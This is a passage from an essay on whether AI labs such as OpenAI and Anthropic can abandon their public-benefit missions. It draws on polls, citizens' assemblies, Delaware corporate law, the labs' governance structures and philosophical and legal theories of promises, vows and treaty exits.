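The best-known attempt to give the public a say over advanced AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work would be safe and under control, and the plan has "strong public buy-in". The statement has at least 71,390 online signatures. That is nearly nine times the 8,200 refusals in the calculation above, though signing a petition against superintelligence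 isn't the same as refusing to release a lab.

The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or appoint anyone to judge whether it exists. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarises a poll that the institute published at the launch. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that AI developers hadn't been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had. But the poll covered only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow from the 5% figure, since the other respondents may dislike the lack of regulation without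 opposing a race, or have no opinion.

A later poll of 1,004 likely American voters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the buy-in condition, found that 69% supported a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give "only broad indicators" of how people might judge a particular proposal.

The Statement claims only moral authority, so governments would have to turn it into law. If they did, public buy-in would help to lift the ban. Lifting it would permit OpenAI to build superintelligence but wouldn't release it from its promise that everyone would benefit. People might well agree to lift the ban because they expected OpenAI to keep that promise. The public also couldn't lift the ban alone, because the scientists would have to agree.

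### Consultations and citizens' assemblies

The labs have run their own experiments with public input. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave, and said the results wouldn't bind it. Later that year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on them. These exercises gave the companies advice about how their products should behave, but nobody asked the participants whether the companies could abandon their missions.

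Citizens' assemblies go further than surveys, because their members spend weeks studying and discussing a subject. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) recalls the global assembly of 2021, in which 100 people drawn by lot wrote a declaration on the future of the planet. The organisers presented the declaration at a UN climate conference, but the magazine concedes that it had no effect, and blames the politicians.

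A second assembly met online from January to March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. According to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), an algorithm picked points on the world map, giving more weight to populous regions and slightly more to those that climate change threatens. Local organisations then looked for candidates near each point. The 105 members, from 60 countries and territories, spent 42 hours in discussion and produced the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. The organisers say on their website that the assembly isn't meant to replace governments.

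If a lab put its mission to an assembly like this, each member would stand for about 78 million people. With a random draw, the assembly would have a 28% chance of including none of the 100 million losers. A much bigger sample would fix that, but even a perfect one would only show what people would probably say if the lab asked them. Even if 99% of people in Ben's position would let Ann off, Ben might not.

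Assemblies can have more force when the law provides a way to act on their proposals. Fortune mentions the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to successful referendums. The assemblies made recommendations, and voters then changed the constitution under a rule it already contained.

More recent proposals for AI are cautious about authority too. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Frazier suggests that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans should choose three sets of principles for AI models, and that labs should have to adopt one to win federal contracts. Labs could refuse and forgo the contracts, so the council's power would come from the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both labs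 and governments. They think rivals would slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same, and that evaluators hired by the labs can't provide that trust. Their assembly would help labs hold back, which is nearly the opposite of releasing them.

### Whether a vote is better than a board's decision

The best argument for a vote is that it improves on the likely alternative, a decision by a few directors. A referendum would at least ask many of the people who hold the claims. The lab would have to explain its reasons in public, and its opponents would have time to reply. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that Americans distrust the institutions in charge of AI as well as the technology, and that involving the public could restore some trust. A 90% yes vote would also be decent evidence that the promise had become bad for most people, and much better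 evidence than a board's assurance.

A sceptic would reply that the vote only changes who gets the blame. If a lab wins its referendum, drops its mission and causes a disaster, it can tell the victims that humanity chose this. But the lab picked the date, wrote the question and had far more to spend on the campaign than Clara did. Many voters would have asked its chatbot what the question meant. Directors can be sued or replaced, but nobody can hold 2.5 billion voters to account, and each can truthfully say that one vote made no difference.

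I think the sceptic is right about a yes vote but not about a no vote. A yes vote could release the lab only if majorities had the power to waive other people's claims, which they don't seem to have. A no vote doesn't require that power, because it leaves the duty in place. So a lab could sensibly promise never to change its mission without a worldwide vote, and to treat a no as final, without claiming that a yes would release it. If the lab would go ahead even after a no, the vote would offer people only a share of the blame for the change.

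If the public voted yes, the lab would still have to deal with the people who refused to release it. It might go ahead anyway because keeping the promise had become disastrous, but then it would have a good excuse and no release, like Ann when she stopped at the accident.

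## How the labs' own documents allow the mission to be changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both state their missions in their certificates of incorporation, which Delaware law lets them amend without a worldwide vote. Once a company changes its mission this way, its directors no longer have to pursue the old one, and nobody can sue them for neglecting it from then on. Clara might still think the company owes her what it promised, but inside the company the amendment would work much like a release.

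### Delaware's rules for changing a purpose

Suppose a public benefit corporation exists to cure malaria, and its managers would rather sell mosquito nets. Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets out what they have to do:

1. The directors pass a resolution that proposes the new wording and declares it advisable.
2. The stockholders vote. The change needs a majority of all the votes that exist, so anyone who doesn't vote in effect votes no.
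3. If the change would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately.
4. The company files the amendment with Delaware's secretary of state.

A certificate can require more than a simple majority, and removing that requirement then takes at least the same vote. Malaria patients have no part in any of these steps. A listed company must publish the proposal before the vote, so patients could at least read about it, but an unlisted company can finish the process before any outsider hears of it.

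When Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, changing or dropping the public benefit required the votes of two thirds of the shares. The legislature abolished that rule in 2020, so companies that had not copied it into their own certificates lost its protection. The ordinary rule lets stockholders adopt this corporate form or abandon it. Veeva Systems, a software company that Ortutay mentions, was already publicly traded when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021, and its stockholders could reverse the change.

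A merger can have the same effect if the surviving company has no public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down such an offer for the public's sake, but the law doesn't require them to.

Under section 367, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic was expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and 2% of that is $30 billion. Now that it has listed, 2,000 people with $1,000 of shares each could sue together. They would probably lose, because under section 365 directors meet their duty if they were informed and had no personal stake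 in the decision, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it.

Section 365 also provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. So Clara would have no claim if it depended on the statute. But the section covers directors' duties, and a company can make promises outside its certificate.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's company can't change its mission without the nonprofit's agreement and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. On paper, this is a better safeguard than Delaware's default rule, because the nonprofit exists to serve the mission and doesn't answer to investors.

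However, almost the same people run the nonprofit and the company. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the company's. He could object to a change, but the other directors could outvote him, even if he were joined by the second nonprofit-only director whom OpenAI agreed to name. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each, which may help them notice a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

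The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. It could use this power to remove directors who neglected the mission, or to install directors who wanted to change it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that this power protects the mission much. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports his view that Altman himself selected the current board. Fried doesn't expect the board to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades, under people who are not yet known.

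OpenAI's directors have used their power over management once, when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the directors reversed their decision, and those most concerned about safety lost their seats. The staff had a veto in practice, though no clause gave them one, because the company was worth little without them. A list of formal powers therefore leaves out some of the people who can override a mission.

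According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also testified that the Safety and Security Committee's requests for more data had held up models many times besides the two delays it formally requested, and that nobody in the company had pushed back. This is decent evidence that the committee can delay models, but weaker evidence that it would win a serious dispute, since it doesn't seem to have had one and OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the delays happened.

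OpenAI could also weaken the committee without removing any of its powers, by interpreting them narrowly. The committee's approval right covers "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets those words. For example, if a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon counts as an ordinary business decision, the committee has no right to stop it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract terms that give the committee its rights.

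OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the committee's rights will survive the sale. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements if the structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable price. Investors could prompt such a request without a vote, by offering less for the shares while the nonprofit stayed in control.

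### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

In 2023 Anthropic set up its own guardian, which *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special share, Class T, that lets them elect some of the directors. The number they elect was to grow to a majority.

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, but didn't say how large. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust on terms nobody outside the company had seen. The company's certificate, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set out two ways to make such a change. One required the agreement of 85% of the ordinary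 voting power, excluding the Trust's own share. The other required separate votes by different groups of investors, including three quarters of the votes of most of the preferred stock.

Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, liked this "kill switch". They cite Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker Unilever bought in 2000, as a cautionary tale. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission and were hard to remove. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. A year later Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the directors had tried to stop. Fried thinks guardians who know that investors can remove them will push less hard and so last longer.

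That may be good advice for a company that wants to stay in business, but it means the guardian can protect Clara only as far as investors will tolerate, and investors have the most to gain when a company drops an expensive promise. The Ben & Jerry's case is also a poor argument for giving investors a formal veto, because Unilever defeated the directors without one.

Anthropic changed these arrangements when it sold shares to the public, which it had done by 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Trust still elects a majority of the board, but the seven co-founders now share a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The revised prospectus gives each founder who stays one vote on how to vote that share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Four founders can therefore decide most questions, although the seven together own only about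 a tenth of the company.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when no majority of the founders can agree, the votes of their share split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

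Unless Anthropic's certificate sets a higher bar, a majority of the directors would have to propose a change to its purpose clause, and the founders' 50.1% would be enough to pass it. On a board of seven, that means four directors and four founders. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and founders, so as few as six people could change the clause. The Trust would choose at least four of the seven directors, so at least one director it chose would have to agree, and the Trust could replace that director if it acted quickly.

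This protection depends on the Trust filling its seats. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board, but one director resigned in May. Kingston, a business ethics professor, then counted three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. He also worried that the trustees knew a good deal about foreign policy and economics but less about the risk of losing control of AI.

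The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors they elect, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

The old route for abolishing the Trust makes little sense after the listing. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, so if the 85% threshold still applied to those votes, investors could never reach it alone. The founders would need about 70% of the public's votes to reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the Trust together with the employees, who have their own Class E shares for votes on certain protections. If he is right, overruling the Trust now requires the employees' consent instead of the investors'.

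Employees are probably a better check than investors. Many joined because of the mission, and together they can have a lot of power. But they also own shares, and OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive whom the safety-minded directors had dismissed.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust ends. A Reuters report on KSL, a Utah news site, quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Abolishing the Trust therefore wouldn't end Anthropic's duty, though it would remove a body that checks whether the company meets it.

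Once the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of stockholders will need longer to take over the board. But those stockholders could then pass an amendment if the board proposed one. By the time Dana is born in 2160, all seven founders will be dead, and the Trust, if it still exists, will be her main protection against a board that wants a different purpose.

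### Changes that need no amendment

The amendment rules cover only what a company has put in its certificate. OpenAI and Anthropic have made many of their more specific commitments elsewhere, and those are much easier to drop.

OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission on its nonprofit's tax form without a stockholder vote. Fried considers this less important than it looks, because the attorneys general still require the nonprofit to focus on safety and security. He is probably right about the legal effect, but the example shows how little OpenAI had to do to change the words that the public sees.

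A more serious case is the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, and to help it. The pledge covers only rivals that share OpenAI's values, and OpenAI suggested that it might typically apply when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The operating principles that Altman published in April 2026 leave the pledge out. That omission does not cancel it, because the Charter is still in force and the 2025 agreements require the company to adopt it as the principles for carrying out its mission.

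OpenAI's Charter pledges that if a rival that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Not For Private Gain has reasonably asked OpenAI to confirm that it stands by this pledge and to explain how it has prepared to honour it. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, so the pledge could stay in the Charter for ever without OpenAI having to act on it. A rival could turn down OpenAI's help, but it couldn't excuse OpenAI from the promise to stop competing, because that promise was meant to protect everyone from a race.

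Anthropic made its own promise about racing in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it published a new version without that pledge, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. Under the policy's own rules, the board could make this change after consulting the Trust, without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

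The argument may be correct, but like Ann's account of the road accident, it is a justification rather than a release. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the lab keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic could reply that the race has become much faster since then, and that it always said it would revise the policy.

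Mowshowitz takes the share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On that reading, any one rival that keeps racing can release Anthropic from its duty to slow down, a power nobody meant to give it, whatever Clara or the Trust would prefer.

### xAI's quiet exit

Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its legal commitment altogether. It registered in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a general commitment to society and the environment. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had ended this status by May 2024, about three months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit against OpenAI.

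The records were public, but the change didn't make the news for more than a year. xAI's commitment was vaguer than OpenAI's mission, and no nonprofit or trust oversaw it, so nobody was responsible for noticing the change. Musk might say he never promised humanity anything through a Nevada filing. Even so, the episode is a fair example of how easily an ordinary benefit corporation's owners can abandon its purpose if they change their minds.

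### Whether the exits were part of the promise

The table sets out who can use each of these powers in practice.

| What can change | Who can change it | What it takes | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of any Delaware public benefit corporation | Its directors and stockholders | A majority of all votes, unless the certificate requires more | None, beyond a public filing |
| OpenAI's mission | The company, with the nonprofit's agreement | A decision by two boards with nearly the same members | 21 days' notice to California's attorney general, who can sue |
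| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI and the attorney general | Written consent of both | The attorney general himself |
| OpenAI's operating principles | OpenAI's management | Publishing a new version | None, though the Charter still applies |
| Anthropic's purpose clause | The directors, then the stockholders | By default a majority of votes, which the founders have | None |
| Anthropic's Trust, before the listing | Investors, without the trustees' consent | 85% of votes, or several separate votes | None |
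| Anthropic's Trust, since the listing | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Votes of their special shares | None |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Its board | A decision after consulting the Trust | None |
| xAI's benefit status | The company and its owners | A filing in Nevada | None |

A lab's lawyers could argue that none of these changes breaks a promise, because the power to make them existed from the start. If Ann had said, "I'll drive your mother unless my sister needs the car," and the sister did need it, Ann would be free without anyone releasing her. Every Delaware certificate can be amended, and anyone could have looked that up in 2021. On this view, Anthropic promised to pursue humanity's benefit only for as long as its certificate required it.

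But a condition has to be more than the promisor's own decision. "Unless my sister needs the car" leaves Ann bound until something happens that she doesn't control, while "unless I change my mind" leaves her free all along. The power of Anthropic's directors and founders to amend the purpose clause between them is much closer to "unless I change my mind." The need for the attorney general's consent to a change in OpenAI's memorandum is closer to the condition about Ann's sister, because he doesn't work for OpenAI. The old rule for Anthropic's investors is in between, since 85% is hard to get but the investors stood to gain from agreeing.

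Someone who accepted Anthropic's promise in 2023 could have learned that a supermajority of stockholders might change the Trust, but not about a founders' share that didn't exist until 2026. Even if the first power was part of the promise, Anthropic couldn't add the second later without asking, just as Ann can't ring Ben on Monday night and mention her sister for the first time. The 2023 disclosure was also about the Trust, and a right to replace the guardian of a duty doesn't include a right to drop the duty.

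OpenAI has a weaker case than Anthropic for saying its documents allow the mission to be changed. Its 2018 Charter has no clause for ending the duty to humanity, and a year later the company said it was committed to the mission however the world evolved. People hearing that would not have assumed an exception for amendments.

A lab's mission may be best compared to a marriage vow. Most couples who promise to stay together for life know that the law allows divorce, but few think this makes the vow empty or write a divorce clause into it. A spouse who leaves is using a legal power and may still be breaking a promise. Some couples do take the vow to mean "for as long as this works", and a lab could have promised the public something similar, though that would have been less impressive. Even then, a spouse who wants a divorce has to tell the other, which suggests that a lab would have to tell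 the public it was changing its mission.

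## Ways out of a promise that nobody can release

A promise that nobody can release can still stop binding the person who made it, and the same may be true of a lab's mission. For example, Ann promises Ben, who is dying, that she will give his piano to the village school. Once he is dead, nobody can release her. His sister can't, and the school can only turn the piano down. But if the school burns down the next week, nobody would expect Ann to deliver the piano.

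### Promises to the dead and to God

One might doubt that Ann owes a dead man anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you make a promise on a desert island to someone who then dies. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the dead man has no expectations to disappoint. Act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences, struggle to explain why you should keep it, and critics have used the case against them. If the critics are right, a promise can still bind you after the only person who could release you has died.

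Someone who makes a vow to God can't simply ask God for a release either. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas addressed this problem in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the part New Advent translates as *Question 88. Vows*. He thought that a person who takes a vow makes a law for himself and, like a lawmaker, can't foresee every case. If what he vowed turns out to be evil, useless or an obstacle to something better, someone has to decide that the vow doesn't apply. A bishop or other prelate can grant a dispensation, which frees the person from the vow, or commute the vow by setting another task in its place.

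The prelate stands in God's place and declares what God would find acceptable. He isn't waiving something that belongs to God, so a dispensation is more like a ruling on what the vow covers than like Ben's call to cancel the lift. Aquinas calls him a dispenser, not a master. If the prelate, for no apparent reason, excuses someone from a vow to enter a monastery, that person still sins by staying out. If there is real doubt, the person may rely on the prelate's decision.

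A lab's mission could have an authority like this only if three things were true:

1. Somebody would have to stand in humanity's place. Catholics believe that the prelate's authority comes from Christ, and so from the promisee's side. Humanity has appointed nobody, and a judge whom the lab appointed would get his authority from the promisor.
2. This authority could decide only whether the mission still did people any good in the case at hand. It couldn't trade the mission away.
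3. It would have to protect the people who stood to lose. Aquinas thought that we make vows for our own benefit, since God needs nothing from us, whereas humanity needs a good deal from an AI lab.

Catholic law is stricter when other people stand to lose. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, a parish priest can dispense his parishioners from private vows for a just cause, but not if this injures a right that others have acquired. If someone has sworn an oath and the people who would lose by a dispensation refuse to give up their claim, only the pope's office can grant one. So if Clara refused, the case would go to the pope's office, and humanity has no equivalent authority.

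A lab could give someone the authority to end its obligation by writing that authority into a new promise. For example, it could promise to share its profits unless an independent panel found that sharing them had become harmful. The obligation would then depend on a ruling that the lab didn't control. OpenAI and Anthropic included nothing like this in their mission statements.

### When another duty outweighs the promise

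Suppose you promise a friend that you'll go on holiday with her. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, thinks that your promise excludes some reasons for staying at home, such as a better invitation, but not every reason. If you injure yourself badly enough before you leave, the promise no longer binds you and you don't wrong her by staying. If the injury is slight, but together with the better invitation makes it wiser to stay, you may be justified in staying, but you wrong her because you acted on a reason that your promise excluded.

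He also imagines someone who has promised a life-saving drug to one group of patients and then learns that it could save more people in another group. Even if she is right to give it to the larger group, she wrongs the first one, because her promise ruled out using the drug to save others. She should ask the first group for forgiveness, not only understanding.

A lab could face a similar choice. Suppose it has promised villages like Clara's free use of a model that diagnoses illness, and then needs all its computers for a month to design a vaccine against a new disease. The new duty overrides the promise if it protects weightier interests than the promise does, as it plausibly does here. The lab would be justified in cutting Clara off for the month, but she would still have a complaint.

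The whole mission is much harder to outweigh, because few things matter more than the good of 8.2 billion people. Investors' returns don't, and a company whose first duty is to humanity has promised not to neglect that duty for their sake. So a lab that wants to drop its mission will usually have to argue that humanity would be better off if it did, which is an argument about what the mission requires rather than what outweighs it.

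### When circumstances have changed

Treaties between states can last for centuries, so international law has had to decide when a change in the world lets a state out. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if:

1. the change is fundamental and the parties didn't foresee it;
2. the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
3. the change radically transforms what the state still has to do;
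4. the state didn't bring the change about by its own breach.

The article also excludes treaties that fix a boundary. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* notes that the rule is also part of customary law, but that states can invoke it only in exceptional circumstances. Argentina went further when it ratified the convention and did not accept that an unforeseen change can ever end a treaty, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry.

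Iceland tried a plea of this kind in a fishing dispute with Britain. In 1961 Britain accepted Iceland's 12-mile fishing limit, and Iceland agreed that Britain could take any dispute about a wider limit to court. Iceland later announced a 50-mile limit. Its prime minister argued that Britain's side of the bargain had become worthless because nearly everyone by then recognised 12 miles. In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* (1973), the International Court of Justice rejected this argument because Iceland had already received the benefits of the deal and so had to "comply with its side of the bargain". Iceland also pointed to the growing pressure on its fish stocks, but this hadn't radically changed the duty in question, which was only to let a court hear the dispute.

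OpenAI could make a similar plea about 2019, when it found that it couldn't raise enough money as a nonprofit. It would have trouble with the second condition, because it said that year that it was committed to its mission however the world evolved. It would probably fail the third as well, since a duty doesn't change just because it becomes more expensive. Like Iceland, it had already received benefits, in its case early donations and a tax exemption.

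Other labs could have a stronger case. Suppose a lab promised to publish all its models back when they could only play board games, and ten years later it trained one that could design a virus. The lab could make the promise, and the public could welcome it, because everyone assumed that publishing was harmless. Publishing the new model would be very different from what the lab had promised.

### When the lab can't do what it said

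Aquinas considered a man who vows to enter a monastery that then refuses to take him. He has to try another if he wanted to live as a monk and chose this monastery because he liked it, but not if he cared only about this monastery. Someone who is unable to keep a vow because of his own fault must do what he still can and also do penance.

The test is whether the lab is unable to keep its promise, not whether keeping it has become unpleasant. If a government seized all of a lab's models, the lab could no longer ensure that they benefited anybody. But it could still publish its safety research and spend its remaining money on people in Clara's position. If instead it had sold its models to a company with no mission, it would be responsible for its inability to keep the promise and would owe more.

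A lab may also be able to keep its promise in a way that it didn't mention. Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promiser communicates, openly or by implication, a reason for doing the thing for the other person's sake, which they call the point of the promise. If a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays and he goes completely deaf, she may play, because the promise no longer has that point.

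The point of a promise also determines what can replace the promised act. A substitute counts only if it clearly serves that point at least as well. If Eve promises Joel that she will wear a red jacket so that he can find her in a crowd, she may wear an equally bright yellow coat if she tells him in time. But if Alice promises to cheer Brandon up by meeting him at the pub, she can't just send him records instead, even if they would improve his week as much, because he could reasonably prefer her company. Catholic law has a similar rule. People who make a private vow can replace it themselves with something equal or better, but someone with the power of dispensation must approve anything less.

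A lab that promised villages free use of one model could give them a better model without asking. If it had promised them a say in how it develops AI, it couldn't send them cheques instead, because a person could reasonably prefer the say. OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. The purpose is fairly clearly to prevent a dangerous race, so giving the rival $10 billion while continuing to race wouldn't satisfy the pledge.

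### The argument from capital and rivals

AI companies usually defend their changes of course by saying that they can't serve humanity without money or without keeping up with rivals. The strongest version of this argument combines several of these ways out. A lab promised to benefit humanity, and its other commitments are means to that end. Frontier AI costs billions of dollars, mostly from investors. If the lab turns them away, or stops work until it has finished its safety tests, somebody less careful will take the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% if the careful lab hurries and stays ahead, but 10% if it pauses and a careless rival overtakes it. Then keeping a pledge to pause would make everyone less safe, Clara included. If the pledge was meant to protect people, that purpose no longer favours pausing, so the lab would need neither a release nor an excuse.

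This is a good argument if those figures are right, but the lab chose them, and it stands to make a fortune if people believe the argument. If its hurry makes the rival hurry too, the risk might be 11% even with the careful lab in front, in which case it should have paused. Three labs could each make the same argument about the other two, though at most one of them can be the most careful.

This is why the lab can't judge its own excuse. Aquinas thought that people easily make mistakes about their own affairs, so someone whose vow of fasting is hurting him should let his superior decide whether he must keep it. He may drop the vow on his own judgment only if it is beyond doubt a serious burden and he can't reach a superior. Ann had nobody to consult when she came upon the road accident, but a lab that spends six months negotiating with investors has plenty of time to consult someone.

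Article 62 comes with a similar safeguard. A state that wants to leave a treaty has to notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects and they can't settle the matter within a year, either can ask for a conciliation commission. Both sides help choose its five members, and it reports within 12 months. Its findings aren't binding, but the state at least has to defend its reasons to people who don't work for it.

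Riedener and Schwind also think that a change of mind doesn't by itself release the promisor. In their example, Rose promises to help Sam baptise his daughter, for the good of the child's soul, and then loses her faith. She still owes him the help if he can reasonably go on believing that baptism will do his daughter good. Similarly, a lab's executives may sincerely believe that racing is best for everyone, but if Clara could look at the same evidence and reasonably prefer a pause, the lab still owes her the pause. Other people might reasonably want the lab to race, and they can give up their own claims, but any pause the lab owes Clara would affect them too.

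The lab has to decide what it does next, because nobody else is in a position to, but it doesn't need the final word on whether its decision was justified. Outsiders can also check whether a smaller departure from the promise would have been enough. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control and still completed its restructuring, which is fairly good evidence that raising capital hadn't required ending that control.

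### What a lab owes after a justified departure

A justification protects you from blame, according to Owens, but the person you let down can still expect an explanation, amends and a request for forgiveness. For a lab, this would mean:

- **Notice.** The lab should announce the change before it acts, while people can still object or protect themselves. If there is no time, it should do so as soon as it can.
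- **Reasons.** It should publish the evidence, including its estimates of what rivals would have done, so that outsiders can check them later. Nobody can notify Dana in 2030, but she could read the record in 2178.
- **Repair.** It should make up for what people lost and return to the promise as far as it can.

Whether someone who has broken a promise must go back to keeping it depends on whether doing so would still serve the promise's purpose. Riedener and Schwind compare a wife who ruins her marriage by having an affair with a father who promised his children he would quit smoking but smokes a few cigarettes at a party. The wife doesn't have to stay celibate after the separation, since that would no longer help the marriage. The father still has to quit, because quitting would still protect his health. A lab's broken pledge to pause usually resembles the father's promise. If the lab skipped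 its tests in March because a rival was about to overtake it, and the rival stopped in June, the lab should run the tests in June.

Repair could also include giving up the profit. Suppose a lab earns an extra $41 billion by releasing a model early, and its excuse is that this would keep people safe. That excuses the early release but doesn't justify keeping the profit, which comes to $5 for everyone alive. The lab might do more good by spending the money on safety research than by paying it out, but then someone else should choose the projects.

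Forgiveness is harder to get. Clara can forgive the lab for what it did to her, but not on behalf of anyone else. If the lab made its promise to humankind as one body, nobody can accept the lab's apology.

### Whether a mistaken mission could ever be corrected

Suppose that in 1920 a company promised humanity that it would supply everyone with radium water, which some people then thought was healthy. If nobody can release the company from its promise, it seems that it must keep poisoning people forever. One might conclude that the idea of a mission nobody can end is flawed, because founders make mistakes that later people need to be able to correct.

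But nobody thinks the company would have to continue. In the Bible, Jephthah vows to sacrifice whoever first comes out of his house to meet him, and his daughter comes out first. Aquinas repeats an old judgment that he was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it. The radium company has an easier way out because the purpose of its promise was people's health. Selling radium no longer serves that purpose, so the company may stop. If clean water would serve it, the company might owe people that instead.

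Courts can similarly change a charity's purpose without anyone having to release the trustees. If a fund for smallpox patients has no patients left, a judge can redirect the money to people with another disease, under a doctrine called cy-près.

The broader the purpose, the less often anyone needs to correct it. If a product turns out to harm people, a lab that promised to benefit humanity already has a reason to withdraw it. But a broad purpose is also easier for the lab to reinterpret, so an outside judge needs to review the lab's corrections as much as its excuses.

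Even a promise to benefit humanity could be a mistake. Suppose people in 2100 discover that AI systems can suffer, and that the cheapest way to benefit humans is to make billions of them miserable. Riedener and Schwind think that a promise can't give you a duty to do something wrong, though you may have to serve its purpose in some decent way. On their view, the lab would have to find a kinder way to benefit people, and doing so would not break its promise. Owens thinks that a promise to do wrong can sometimes bind you, so the lab might be right to break its promise but still owe people an apology. On either view, the lab could stop the cruelty at once, without waiting for all 8.2 billion people to release it.

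The objection still has some force when a lab correctly believes its promise was a mistake but can't convince anyone else. It would then have to keep a bad promise or break it openly and take the blame. A lab that can't persuade a single independent judge is probably wrong, but some labs in that position will be right, and people will be worse off if those labs wait for permission.
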